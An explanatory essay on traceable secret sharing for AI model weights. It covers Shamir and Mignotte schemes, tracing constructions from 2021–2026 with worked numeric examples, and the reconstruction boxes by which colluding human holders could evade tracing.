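# Traceable secret sharing: can cryptography identify the holders who leak shares of model weights?

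## Secret shares, model weights and the forms a leak can take

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for dividing data among several parties so that any large enough group of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, and G. R. Blakley, in a separate paper the same year, introduced it as a way to keep cryptographic keys safe. More recently, researchers have looked at related techniques for dividing control over AI models. Secret sharing prevents groups that are too small from recovering the data, but it gives the data's owner no way to find out who sold their pieces, which matters a good deal for AI models. Traceable secret sharing is meant to provide one. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan gave the first definition and construction in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021).

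The owner (cryptographers often say "dealer") splits a secret into n shares and gives one to each of n holders. The threshold t is the smallest number of shares that can rebuild the secret, and any t or more holders form a quorum. The number of holders who collude is f, and when f is smaller than t they are a below-threshold coalition.

### Shamir's scheme in small numbers

Shamir began with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir used a polynomial instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1. The secret's owner picks a random polynomial of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each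 holder one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 7, with three holders and a threshold of two. The polynomial is then a line, and the owner draws its slope at random, say 3:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Holders 1 and 2 see the value rise by 3 in one step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to find that the value at 0 is 7. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and the same 7. Holders 2 and 3 also get 7.

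A single holder should learn nothing about the secret. With ordinary whole numbers, however, someone who holds 10 and knows that the slope is a positive whole number can rule out every secret from 10 upwards. Shamir therefore worked modulo a prime number p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. With p = 17, the three shares are still 10, 13 and 16, but the slope can now be any whole number from 0 to 16. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope puts the line through (1, 10). The slope is 3 if the secret is 7, 10 if it is 0, and 15 if it is 12. All 17 secrets therefore remain equally likely to holder 1, however much computing power that holder has.

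Once holders 1 and 2 have found the line, they can evaluate it anywhere, including at x = 3, where they get 16, which is exactly holder 3's share. If the point (3, 16) later turns up for sale, holder 3 may have sold it or the other two may have computed it, and there is no way to tell which from the number. *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) points out that any quorum can also generate everybody's shares in the practical verifiable versions of Shamir's scheme, in which holders can check that the owner gave them valid shares. The owner, who chose the line, can compute every share alone.

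Shamir did offer one defence against leaks. The owner can keep the secret and change the line, for instance to 7 + 2x, and issue the new shares 9, 11 and 13. A thief who combines the old share (1, 10) with the new share (2, 11) will compute 9 instead of the secret, 7. Replacing shares regularly helps against a thief who collects them slowly, but not against holders who combine their current shares.

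### What it means to split a model's weights

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), following a study by Nevo and colleagues, defines model weights as the learnable parameters of a machine learning model. These are the numbers that training adjusts. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes the weights as amounting to a single computer file, and argues that obtaining this file is functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

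Shamir advised cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately, and the same method works for a file of weights. The 7 in the example could be one block, and the owner would repeat the procedure for every block in the file, using a fresh random line each time. Each holder ends up with a file about as large as the model, full of numbers that look random.

Theft is one reason to split model weights into shares. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, although as of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. If t or more separate organisations hold the shares, an intruder has to break into t of them. Hardware can serve the same purpose. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders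 in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work. The ten they scored as most important included hardware enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that protect a model while it runs, and tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights.

The other reason is control. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term *shared model governance* for arrangements in which training or inference (running the finished model) requires the agreement of all parties. Two companies that paid for a model together might want this, as might governments that distrust each other. For governments, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining a model's weights to a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify and that also holds against insiders. Joint control has been tried at least once. *Enabling External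 Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran an evaluation in which the government body and the company could each approve or refuse every necessary computation. They used a secure enclave and GPT-2, an old public model. The trial is evidence that such a veto can work between a state and a firm, but it provides little evidence about secret shares.

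Model splitting is a cruder way to divide a model and is easily confused with secret sharing. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed giving each party a disjoint subset of the parameters. For example, Alice keeps the first layer of the network, Bob keeps the rest, and they pass intermediate results back and forth. Alice can read the parameters in her layer directly. Bob can replace her layer with random numbers and retrain, so the arrangement protects Alice only to the extent that retraining takes a lot of computation. With Shamir shares, by contrast, t − 1 holders have no part of the model to start from.

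The holders may then simply store their shares. This keeps the model safe but idle, and before anyone can run it in the ordinary way, a quorum has to reassemble the weights, which puts the whole file on some machine. Alternatively, the holders can run the model on the shares themselves using secure multiparty computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other.

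For example, suppose the owner shares a second weight, 4, with the line 4 + x, so that the holders get 5, 6 and 7. Each holder adds their two shares, which gives 15, 19 and 23 (leaving out the remainders modulo p). These results lie on the line 11 + 4x, so any two of them give 11, which is 7 + 4, without anyone revealing either weight. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder and accounts for much of the overhead of MPC. One example of MPC applied to a model is *SECO* (2024), a design for private inference in which a gateway server keeps the first layers and two other servers each hold one of two random shares of the later linear layers.

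Under MPC the weights need never exist in one place, but the holders work with their shares at every query. They also produce shares of all the intermediate results, which a buyer may find valuable too. The secrecy is perfect only as long as the parties do not collude, a condition that Martic and colleagues state in passing.

### Passive pooling

Holders can collude without doing anything the protocol could detect. In *passive pooling*, they follow all its rules and combine their shares somewhere else. Gong, Kate and colleagues, in *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describe "external unobserved communication channels", such as a rented cloud server that computes on encrypted data.

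Holders who pool in this way send exactly the same protocol messages as holders who do not, so a check that uses only those messages gives the same result in both cases.

For this reason, much of the existing work on cheating holders is of limited use here. Verifiable secret sharing catches a holder who submits a false share. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) extends the idea to quantum information and also gives publicly checkable proofs of compliance to everyone who behaved properly during reconstruction, which leaves whoever forged a share under suspicion. Two holders who privately work out the 7 have forged nothing, so they would receive proofs too. The paper also limits its guarantees to malicious groups below the threshold, because a larger group can rebuild and leak the secret from its own shares.

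### Four forms of leak

An investigator who cannot watch the holders can still examine whatever they sell. How much that reveals depends on the goods.

Goyal and colleagues open with a story about such a sale. Alice has stored her data on n servers. Trudy, a collector, advertises $100 to each server for a function of its share, which she has designed to remove anything that could identify the seller. Bob runs one of the servers and is losing business to bigger cloud providers. He finds no way for Alice to prove anything against him in court. He also reasons that if too few others sell, his share is useless to Trudy and Alice loses nothing, and if many sell, he would be the only one to miss out on the money, so he decides to sell.

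Most later papers study a version of this trade in which a coalition of fewer than t holders sells a *reconstruction box*, a program that contains f leaked shares and outputs the secret once the buyer supplies t − f more. In the example, holder 1 could sell a program containing (1, 10), and a buyer who got (2, 13) elsewhere could enter it to recover the secret, 7. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) states that classical secret sharing has no mechanism for holding such sellers accountable.

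A quorum has more to offer. In *threshold decryption* the owner splits a decryption key, and each holder uses a key share to produce a partial decryption; t of these together reveal the message. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, consider a quorum that builds a *decoder*, a program that decrypts messages with no further help. The case is relevant to AI if the owner encrypts the weights and shares only the key. (Fewer than t holders can build a decoder as well, but it needs partial decryptions from others and so resembles a reconstruction box.)

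A quorum can also rebuild the secret and pass it on, which for a model means sending someone the file. Or it can keep the shares and the secret and anonymously sell answers to customers who send in encrypted messages or questions for the model.

| Form of leak | Who can do it | What the buyer receives | What an investigator could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction box | Fewer than t holders | A program that outputs the secret when given t − f more shares | The box, by feeding it chosen shares and studying its outputs |
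| Decoder | t or more holders | A program that decrypts without help | The decoder, by feeding it chosen ciphertexts |
| Rebuilt secret | t or more holders | The secret itself, such as the file of weights | A copy of the secret, identical whichever quorum rebuilt it |
| Service | t or more holders | Decrypted messages or model outputs | Only the replies; the program and the shares stay with the colluders |

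Boneh and colleagues doubt that buyers would want the service. Their main application is a blockchain on which transactions stay encrypted until they are final, and seeing them early is worth money. The colluders running the service would see each message before the customer did, and could use it themselves and stop serving the customer. This objection is fair for auctions and trading, but it seems weaker for a language model, where the customer wants an answer to a question and loses little if the colluders read it first.

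When the leak is the rebuilt secret or a service, the remedy can't depend on the investigator having a program to examine. One candidate is to give each party a differently marked copy, using a *fingerprinting code*. This is a set of codewords, one per party, built so that a word mixed from several of them can still be traced to a contributor. Another is *snitching*, in which a colluder proves to a judge that another holder took part in an illegal reconstruction.

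### What a tracing scheme promises

*Black-box tracing* means identifying the leakers only by querying a box or decoder, without reading its code. The restriction is sensible because sellers can scramble a program until its code is unreadable, but it must still answer queries if they want anyone to buy it. The original scheme of Goyal and colleagues was not fully black-box. Its tracer also needs the material that the sellers submitted to Trudy and a description of the functions she asked them to apply. Alice might obtain both if Trudy were her agent or if the police seized them.

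Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* sets out a later form of traceable secret sharing, in which the owner produces a *tracing key* and a *verification key* along with the shares. An investigator needs the tracing key to run a trace, and a judge needs the verification key to check the result. A scheme has to pass two tests, which cryptographers write as games against an adversary.

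The first concerns *traceability*, the guarantee that a working box can be traced to holders who built it. The adversary picks fewer than t holders to corrupt, receives their shares, and builds any box it likes. It wins if the box rebuilds the secret often enough and the trace either names the wrong set of holders or names the right set with a proof that the judge rejects. Hoffmann's definition requires the trace to name every contributor, whereas the basic definition of Goyal and colleagues requires at least one.

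*Non-imputability* guarantees that nobody can fabricate accepted evidence against an innocent holder. In the game for this property, the adversary gets both keys and every share except the victim's, and wins if it produces a proof against the victim that the judge accepts. A scheme is secure if the adversary's chance of winning either game is negligible.

Plain Shamir sharing fails the non-imputability test if possession of a share counts as proof. An accuser who holds (1, 10) and (2, 13) can compute (3, 16) and present it as something holder 3 leaked. A traceable scheme therefore has to put something into each share that the other holders cannot calculate. The investigator must be able to recognise it when a box reveals it, but must not be able to invent it beforehand. Goyal and colleagues require this protection even against an owner who cheats and conspires with all the other holders.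 Hoffmann uses a weaker definition, which assumes an honest owner and guards against a dishonest investigator. Assuming the owner is honest is a substantial assumption when weights are split between rival states, one of which may well have trained the model. Baghery and colleagues drop that assumption and require that a cheating owner working with all the other holders cannot frame an honest holder.

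In both games, the box also answers each query as if it were the first. A *stateful* box or decoder keeps information about earlier queries, and may change its behaviour or shut down when a query looks like a test.

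## Tracing a reconstruction box built from too few shares

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan designed the first traceable scheme to deal with Trudy, the collector who pays holders for functions of their shares. Trudy publishes one function for each holder, along with a program that contains no shares. Given enough of the functions' outputs, the program produces the secret or some information about it. Each holder can sell alone, without conspiring with the others.

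Trudy can make the functions as difficult to work with as she likes. A function might encrypt the share so that only her program can decrypt it, and she can also obfuscate the program's code. She can guard against holders who submit invalid data, for instance by checking that the submissions lie on a single polynomial.

### What the owner has to work with

Goyal and colleagues add two algorithms to the usual ones for sharing and rebuilding. *Trace* takes Trudy's functions, the outputs she collected and the owner's records from the sharing, and it can run Trudy's program many times. It returns the name of one seller and evidence against them. *Judge* takes the name, the evidence and the owner's records, and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty. Their model represents a holder who sold nothing with a constant function, whose output does not depend on the share.

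Alice, the owner in the story, needs the collected outputs because the program itself contains no secrets. By contrast, in *traitor tracing*, an older technique for encrypted broadcasts, subscribers build an illegal decoder around their own keys, so an investigator needs only the decoder. Alice has a single sample of what the holders submitted. She could make fresh shares, apply Trudy's functions to them and run the program on the results as often as she liked, but she would learn only about the shares she had just made.

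The guarantee also covers a program that gives only a hint about the secret. Suppose the secret is one of two values, s₀ and s₁. The guarantee applies if the probability that the program answers 0 differs by at least ε between the two cases.

This kind of tracing does not cover a collector who has the holders run an MPC protocol that gives the collector only the secret. Goyal and colleagues leave that case to future work and regard tracing in general as a limited deterrent.

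### A string that the owner never sees

With ordinary Shamir shares, Alice can't prove anything, because she knows every share and could have produced every submission herself. Delivering the shares through a secure two-party computation that hides them from her can protect honest holders, but it is then unclear how she would trace dishonest ones. Goyal and colleagues therefore build each share from a part that only the holder knows and a part that depends on masks that Alice chooses.

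Let λ be the length of the secret in bits, say 128. The owner and holder i proceed as follows:

1. Alice splits the secret with Shamir's method. This gives an ordinary share of λ bits for holder i, which she keeps to herself.
2. For each of the λ bit positions she draws a random mask R, also λ bits long, and splits the mask into n Shamir shares.
3. She and the holder run a two-party computation for each position. It picks a random string L whose inner product with R equals the corresponding bit of the holder's ordinary share.
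4. The holder receives L and one share of the mask. Alice receives only a *one-way image* of L, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The inner product of two bit strings is 1 if the number of places where both have a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. If the mask is 1011 and the share bit is 1, the string L could be 0110, which has a 1 in common with the mask only in the third place. Eight of the sixteen four-bit strings, including 0110, give the same share bit, so Alice learns little about L from the mask and the bit.

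To reconstruct the secret, t holders first pool their mask shares to recover the masks. The inner products then give them the bits of their ordinary shares, which they combine as in Shamir's scheme. Fewer than t holders cannot recover the masks, and without them the strings are just random bits.

A single string L that matches the one-way image in Alice's records is enough to convict a holder. Each holder also signs its images at the outset with a key listed in a public directory, so that it can't deny having sent them if it is caught.

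The same design prevents framing. To accuse an honest holder, Alice would have to find a string that matches the image, and the only other information she has is one bit, the inner product. A one-way function stays hard to reverse when one bit leaks. The other holders can't help her because the computation draws each holder's strings separately.

### Getting the string out of the program

Alice must now find out whose string to look for, and then extract 128 bits of it from a program that gives one-bit answers that are sometimes wrong.

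To find a seller, she uses a *hybrid argument*. It involves a sequence of sets of shares, with shares of s₀ at one end and shares of s₁ at the other, in which neighbouring sets differ in only one bit of one holder's ordinary share. The program's behaviour differs by at least ε between the two ends, and there are about 2λ steps for each of the n holders, so at least one step must change the behaviour by roughly ε/(2nλ) or more. If that step alters a bit of holder 4's share, holder 4 must have sold something, because an honest holder's submission is constant and altering that holder's share could not have affected the program's behaviour.

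The row needs 2λ steps per holder, instead of λ, because Alice cannot switch a bit directly from its s₀ value to its s₁ value. The bit is the inner product of her mask with a string she doesn't know. But she can make the bit random by replacing the mask with a fresh random one. The row therefore randomizes the bits of a share one at a time, and then changes them one at a time into the bits of a share of s₁. Alice can skip the first t − 1 holders, because their shares can be the same for both secrets. Any t sellers include at least one of the remaining holders.

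Alice can do all this without opening holder 4's submission, which may be encrypted. Holder 4 has one Shamir share of each mask. Alice keeps that share and gives everyone else new mask shares, so that the mask takes whatever value she wants. She then applies Trudy's functions to the new shares and runs the program on the results, together with holder 4's original submission.

Since she can set the mask to any string y, she can use the program to find the inner product of L and y. She guesses this bit and makes the other holders' shares fit the guess. The program's answer then correctly indicates whether her guess was right somewhat more than half the time.

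*Goldreich-Levin decoding*, a method from 1989, recovers a hidden string from such answers. Suppose L is 0110 and all the answers are correct. Alice asks about y = 1011 and gets 1. She then flips the third bit, asks about 1001 and gets 0. The answers differ, so the third bit of L must be 1, and she can find the other bits in the same way. If some answers are wrong, she can repeat the comparison with many random choices of y and take a majority vote. The full method works as long as the answers are right noticeably more than half the time. Finally, Alice checks the recovered string against the one-way image in her records, and she accuses nobody if it doesn't match.

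### How often the trace succeeds

The trace can fail if the program does well on average but badly with holder 4's particular share. Alice has only one submission from holder 4 and cannot draw another. A simple analysis guarantees a success probability of only about ε/(nλ).

Goyal and colleagues raise this figure in several steps. Any one of a holder's λ strings is enough evidence, which removes the factor λ. They remove the factor n by making Alice's chances against any two holders independent, which gives her several separate attempts at finding a seller.

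The theorem requires t ≥ 4 to guarantee that independence. In the improved construction, all the masks for a given bit position are values of one random polynomial of degree t − 1. Each holder keeps the polynomial's value at one point, and its value at another point serves as that holder's mask. Two holders therefore involve four values, which are independent only if the polynomial has at least four coefficients. Since it has t coefficients, the threshold must be at least four.

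Apart from a small correction, the probability of convicting a seller is then at least

p / (1 + p(n − 1)/n), where p = nε / (2(n − t + 1)).

With five holders, a threshold of four and a program that never errs, ε is 1 and p is 1.25, so the bound is 62.5 per cent. If ε is only 0.1, the bound falls to about 11 per cent. These are minimums, and a real trace may do better. Still, holders who contribute to a poor program have a better chance of escaping identification, although what they sold is less useful to Trudy.

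Goyal and colleagues also describe a version for holders who pool their shares before they submit anything. It works for groups of up to t − 1, as long as no holder belongs to two groups, and it makes the shares longer. Another version convicts t − 1 sellers at once, but its guaranteed probability is of the order of (ε/(n − t + 1)) raised to the power t − 1. With the same five holders and an ε of 0.1, that is about one in 8,000. (They apply the scheme to computation on shared data as well.)

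The drawback for large secrets is the size of the shares. Each share contains λ strings and λ mask shares, all λ bits long. With λ = 128, that is 4 kilobytes for every 16 bytes of the secret, or 256 times the size of a Shamir share. A holder can easily store a share of a key, but not a share of a large file of weights.

### A box with the shares inside

Boneh, Partap and Rotem changed the model in *Traceable Secret Sharing: Strong Security and Efficient Constructions*, presented in 2024 alongside their separate work on decoders. They use the reconstruction box described earlier, which contains the colluders' shares. The information that identifies the sellers is now in the box, so the investigator no longer needs anything they submitted. Baghery and colleagues note that the 2024 paper also separates the investigator from the owner and assumes the owner is honest, so the owner can generate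 the shares without a two-party computation.

Hoffmann's definitions mostly follow theirs and fill in the details of the two games from the previous section. In the traceability game, where the tracer must name every contributor, the adversary must choose whom to corrupt before seeing any shares, and the owner draws the secret at random. The box counts as working if it rebuilds the secret from *good* inputs with probability at least ε. In a good input, the supplied shares differ from each other and from those in the box, together lead to a valid secret, and are indistinguishable from shares that the owner would issue.

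In the non-imputability game, the adversary chooses the victim and the secret. In both games, its probability of winning must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ.

For traceability, this is a stricter standard than the 2021 bound. Under that bound, a weak program reduced Alice's chance of convicting anyone. Here the investigator can keep querying a weak box until enough of its answers are right, so the weakness only makes tracing slower. *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) describes the aim of the 2024 model more modestly, as tracing the box to at least one corrupted party. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a working box. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes for which all the earlier guarantees fail.

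### A trace in small numbers

In the earlier example with the secret 7, holders 1 and 2 could compute holder 3's share because everybody knew it was at x = 3. In the Shamir-based scheme from 2024, the owner instead draws a random point x for each holder and tells only that holder. A share is now the pair (x, y), where y is the polynomial's value at x, so it is twice as long as the secret. Hoffmann describes the tracing key as a list F(x₁), …, F(xₙ), where F is a one-way function. An investigator with this list can recognise a holder's point on seeing it but cannot work it out from the list.

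Suppose that the secret is again 7, the threshold is three, and the owner has chosen the polynomial 7 + 3x + x². Two holders have the points 3 and 5, so their shares are (3, 25) and (5, 47). They put both into a box, and the buyer has to supply one more. The investigator has no genuine share to offer and makes up four false ones, in pairs that have the same x but different values of y. A box that interpolates perfectly returns these outputs:

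| Share supplied | Output of the box |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −109/8 |
| (1, 8) | 11/8 |
| (2, 0) | −78 |
| (2, 1) | −73 |

The outputs are not the secret, since the supplied shares are false, but they depend on the hidden points in a predictable way. To rebuild the secret from three shares, the box multiplies each y by a number called a *Lagrange factor* and adds up the results. The factors depend only on the three values of x. With 3 and 5 in the box, the factor for a share supplied at x is

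15 / ((x − 3)(x − 5)).

The investigator doesn't know the 3 and the 5, but can measure the factor. At x = 1, raising y by 8 raises the output by 15, so the factor is 15/8. At x = 2, raising y by 1 raises the output by 5, so the factor is 5. The shares in the box contribute the same amount to both outputs of a pair, so subtracting one output from the other cancels their contribution.

The inverses of these factors are 8/15 and 1/5. They are the values at x = 1 and x = 2 of a polynomial that is zero at the hidden points. This polynomial has the value 1 at x = 0, whichever points are in the box, so the investigator knows three points on a parabola. Only one parabola passes through them:

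(x² − 8x + 15) / 15

Its roots are 3 and 5. The investigator computes F(3) and F(5), finds both values in the tracing key and identifies who leaked. Anyone else who has the list can check the result in the same way. The actual scheme works modulo a large prime, where the same algebra applies.

Each further leaked share adds an unknown coefficient, so this method needs one pair of queries per leaker. Baghery and colleagues describe a tracer who queries the box twice, which would be enough here if only one share had leaked. If the box needs more than one additional share, the investigator also makes up the others and divides out their known effect on the factor. According to Hoffmann, the tracer in the actual scheme uses the tracing key to find the right polynomial in a large set. Only one polynomial fits if the box is perfect, but several could fit if it sometimes gives wrong answers.

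Once the investigator knows the points, they can also solve for the leaked values, 25 and 47. Two shares are one short of the threshold, so the secret remains hidden. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* requires *tracer secrecy*, meaning that a coalition below the threshold should learn practically nothing about the secret even if it has the tracing key.

### Why the points must be hard to guess

If the owner picked the points from the numbers 1 to 100, anyone with the tracing key could apply F to all 100 and learn every holder's point. A dishonest investigator could then produce evidence against any of them. This search is infeasible if the points are drawn from, say, 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

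A small set would also interfere with honest tracing. In the example, a query at x = 3 would give the box two shares at the same point, leaving it with only two distinct points, one too few for a parabola. The formula for the factor would then divide by zero. Such an input is not "good" under the game's definition, so the box may return anything. If the set is large, a random query rarely hits a hidden point.

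The colluders must not get the tracing key either. If they put it in the box, the box can compute F(x) for each supplied share, find that a made-up point is not on the list, and return nothing. Hoffmann concludes that the tracing key has to stay private in both 2024 schemes and in the scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Schemes with public verification have a similar problem, because a box can check supplied shares against public records. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

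### Remainders instead of polynomials

Boneh, Partap and Rotem also made a traceable version of Blakley's scheme, which uses hyperplanes instead of polynomials. They left open whether a traceable scheme could be built from the Chinese remainder theorem. Hoffmann (2024) studied this question, starting from Mignotte's secret sharing scheme.

The theorem says that a number can be determined from its remainders under several divisors if the number is small enough and the divisors have no common factors. For example, suppose three holders have the divisors 11, 13 and 17, the threshold is two, and the secret is 100. The holders receive the remainders 1, 9 and 15. The first two can recover the secret because 100 is the only number below 11 × 13 = 143 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11 and 9 when divided by 13. The other pairs can recover it in the same way.

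Mignotte's scheme gives weaker secrecy than Shamir's. In the example, the secret must lie between 17 and 143, and the first holder can narrow the 125 candidates to 11. Hoffmann accepts this because the intended secret is a random key, which only needs many candidates to remain. Model weights are not random, so the scheme would better suit an owner who encrypts the weights and shares the key than one who shares the weights themselves.

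To make the scheme traceable, Hoffmann has the owner draw each holder's divisor at random from a long public list and reveal it only to that holder. Each share then consists of a remainder and a divisor, which makes it about twice as long as before.

The trace again relies on pairs of queries. Suppose the box contains the first holder's share, which has the divisor 11 and the remainder 1. The investigator supplies the divisor 13 with the remainder 9, and the box returns 100. With the remainder 4, it returns 56. Both answers leave 1 on division by 11, so their difference, 44, must be a multiple of 11. The investigator can then check which divisors on the public list divide 44.

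Hoffmann's paper describes the last step differently, and the printed version appears to contain a mistake. It has the tracer solve two equations for whole numbers X and Y:

u = X + zqY and u′ = X + z′qY

Here u and u′ are the two answers, q is the supplied divisor, and z and z′ are the supplied remainders. The tracer then looks for entries of the list that divide X. In the example, subtracting one equation from the other gives 44 = 65Y, which has no whole-number solution. The equations have no solution for any box that answers correctly, because they require u − u′ to be a multiple of q, and it never is when z and z′ differ. Two terms in the proof's Chinese remainder formula seem to be swapped. The method looks repairable, since the hidden divisors do divide u − u′, but the algorithm as printed would not finish.

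The investigator still has to connect a divisor to a holder. To make this possible, the owner draws a random string for each holder at the outset and records a hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse) of the remainder, divisor and string together. If the list has 2^κ entries and each string is κ bits long, an investigator who has found the divisor and remainder needs at most 2^κ attempts to find the string that gives a recorded hash. Someone framing an innocent holder must also guess the divisor, which takes about 2^(2κ) attempts. With κ = 40, the investigator's search takes up to about a trillion hashes, and framing a holder takes about a trillion times as many. Hoffmann considers a slow trace acceptable because investigators would seldom run one.

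A condition in the security theorem matters more for small groups. The theorem's parameter ρ is chosen so that t − 1 holders are left with at least 2^ρ − 1 possible secrets, and t must be at least ρ + 1. With a threshold of four, the theorem therefore guarantees only seven possible secrets, and 128-bit secrecy would take a threshold of 129. The condition seems to come from a generous allowance for how much the divisors may differ in size. Divisors of nearly equal size might make the condition unnecessary, but a handful of companies or governments could not rely on the theorem in its present form.

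An owner might still want such a scheme because it can give some holders more say than others by giving them larger divisors. For example, suppose three small holders have the divisors 11, 13 and 17, a large holder has 211, and the secret is 1,000. The large holder and any one small holder can recover the secret, because the product of their divisors is at least 211 × 11, or 2,321. The three small holders can also recover it together, because their product is 2,431. Two small holders can't, because their product is at most 221, and the large holder can't do it alone with 211. The large holder in effect has two of the three votes needed.

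With Shamir's scheme, an owner can get the same result by giving the large holder two shares. Hoffmann argues for remainders because they allow more complicated rules. Suppose the only pairs allowed to open the secret are holders 1 and 2 and holders 3 and 4. The owner can choose divisors so that only those two pairs have no common factor. Any other pair's remainders partly repeat the same information and do not determine the secret. To keep such a scheme traceable, the owner must still draw every divisor from a set too large to guess, and the tracer may need more attempts before the made-up shares fit those in the box. Farràs and Guiot extend the 2024 model to arbitrary rules of this kind, with a scheme whose security does not depend on limits to the adversary's computing power.

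## Reconstruction boxes that escape tracing

In the example with the hidden points 3 and 5, the investigator identified two sellers by feeding four made-up shares to their box. This worked because the box answered every time, kept no record of earlier queries, accepted shares the owner had never issued, and gave a useful output for almost any input. But the sellers choose how the box behaves, and a customer who only wants the secret needs none of these properties.

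### A box that answers once

The Shamir-based trace from 2024 needs at least two queries. Baghery and colleagues object that sellers could build a box that destroys itself after the first query, and so sell their shares once without getting caught.

In the example, the investigator would supply (1, 0) and receive −109/8, and the box would then stop working. That output is the sum of three terms, one for the supplied share and one for each hidden share. For any two points in the box, some pair of hidden values would produce the same sum, and no pair of points is more likely than another to produce it, so the investigator learns nothing about who leaked. A customer with the genuine share (1, 11) also gets only one answer, but it is the secret, 7.

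Such a box is harder to build than Baghery and colleagues suggest. If the sellers deliver it as an ordinary file, the investigator can make a hundred copies and query each once. To prevent this, the sellers would have to put the program on hardware that erases itself, or make it contact a server they control before it answers. Baghery and colleagues also raise the objection against the 2021 scheme, where it seems weaker because Alice can run Trudy's published program as often as she needs.

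Their own remedy makes a single reconstruction produce the evidence. Each holder adds a secret value to its share, and the owner and the other holders see only a *commitment*, which fixes the value without revealing it. Anyone who contributes to a reconstruction must prove that the contribution comes from their share. The procedure outputs these proofs along with the secret, or on their own if there are too few shares to rebuild it.

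The sellers' box doesn't have to follow that procedure, though. Baghery and colleagues argue that nobody would buy a share without a valid proof, because the buyer's intended application would check the proof first. That is plausible for a decryption service run by other people, who can turn the buyer away, but much less plausible for a file of weights. Each holder still has an ordinary Shamir share alongside the extra value, and t of those shares give the secret without any proofs. The buyer can check the result by running the model. So the remedy works if somebody other than the buyer controls how the shares are used, but it doesn't help much if the secret is valuable by itself.

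### A box with a memory

A box can also defeat the trace while still working for its customer. It stores its first output and then returns nothing for any query that would give a different result. A customer with genuine shares never notices, because genuine shares always give the same secret. The investigator gets −109/8 for the first made-up share and nothing for the next, which would have given 11/8. To get another answer, the investigator would need a point on the parabola through (1, 0) and the two hidden shares, and can only guess at one.

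Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove that no scheme can guarantee tracing if boxes may be stateful, meaning that they keep information between queries. Such a guarantee would require the tracer to succeed against every working box the colluders could build, but for each scheme, at least one stateful box escapes. A tracer might still catch many others, including badly designed ones.

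The self-destructing box is the simplest stateful box, and it illustrates why a cleverer tracer would not help. Suppose that one of ten holders, picked at random, sells a box that answers a single query with a single bit. The tracer gets a 0 or a 1 and can link each to at most one name, so it accuses the right holder at most two times in ten, whatever scheme the owner chose.

All of this assumes that the investigator cannot reset the box. If the memory is part of a file, the investigator can restore the original file after each query, and the box is then no better at escaping tracing than a stateless one. The investigator cannot reset memory kept on the sellers' own server.

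### Boxes that recognise made-up shares

A box without memory can still reject shares that nobody issued. Luong and colleagues deal with boxes that do this by checking shares against public records, but sellers have at least two methods that need no records.

A box can escape tracing by requiring more shares than it needs to rebuild the secret. In the example, the two hidden shares and one from the customer are enough, but suppose the box requires two from the customer and checks that all four points lie on one parabola. The genuine shares (1, 11) and (2, 17) pass this check. If the investigator makes up (1, 0), the other share has to be (2, 103/8), which nobody can work out without the hidden shares, so the box returns nothing. The customer has to find one more share, and the box falls outside the 2024 definition, under which it has to work with t − f supplied shares.

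The other method works when the model's owner encrypted the weights and split only the key into shares. Sellers who have a copy of the encrypted file can make the box test each rebuilt key on it and return only a key that works. A made-up share produces a wrong key, so the investigator gets no output. The 2024 guarantee doesn't cover this method either, because the colluders in its traceability game receive only their shares and have nothing to test a key against.

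The investigator could ask the owner for genuine shares instead. With a threshold of three and two shares in the box, a genuine share from anyone else lets the box reconstruct the secret. A share already in the box fails, because the box still has only two different shares. The owner could therefore try every holder's share in turn and suspect the holders whose shares fail. But the sellers can program the box to reject, for example, every share that ends in an odd digit. About half of the innocent holders would then look as guilty as the sellers.

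### Boxes made for one buyer

Earlier definitions rule out such selective boxes by assuming that a box works for a reasonable proportion of inputs. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* makes this assumption explicit by counting a box as good if it rebuilds the secret with probability at least ε when it receives the shares of t − f holders chosen at random from outside the coalition.

A box only needs to work with the particular shares its customer has. Suppose there are 21 holders, the threshold is 11, and five holders sell a box. The customer must supply six of the remaining 16 shares, and there are 8,008 ways to choose them. A box that accepts only the customer's combination always works for that customer, but it works for a random set of six only about 0.012 per cent of the time.

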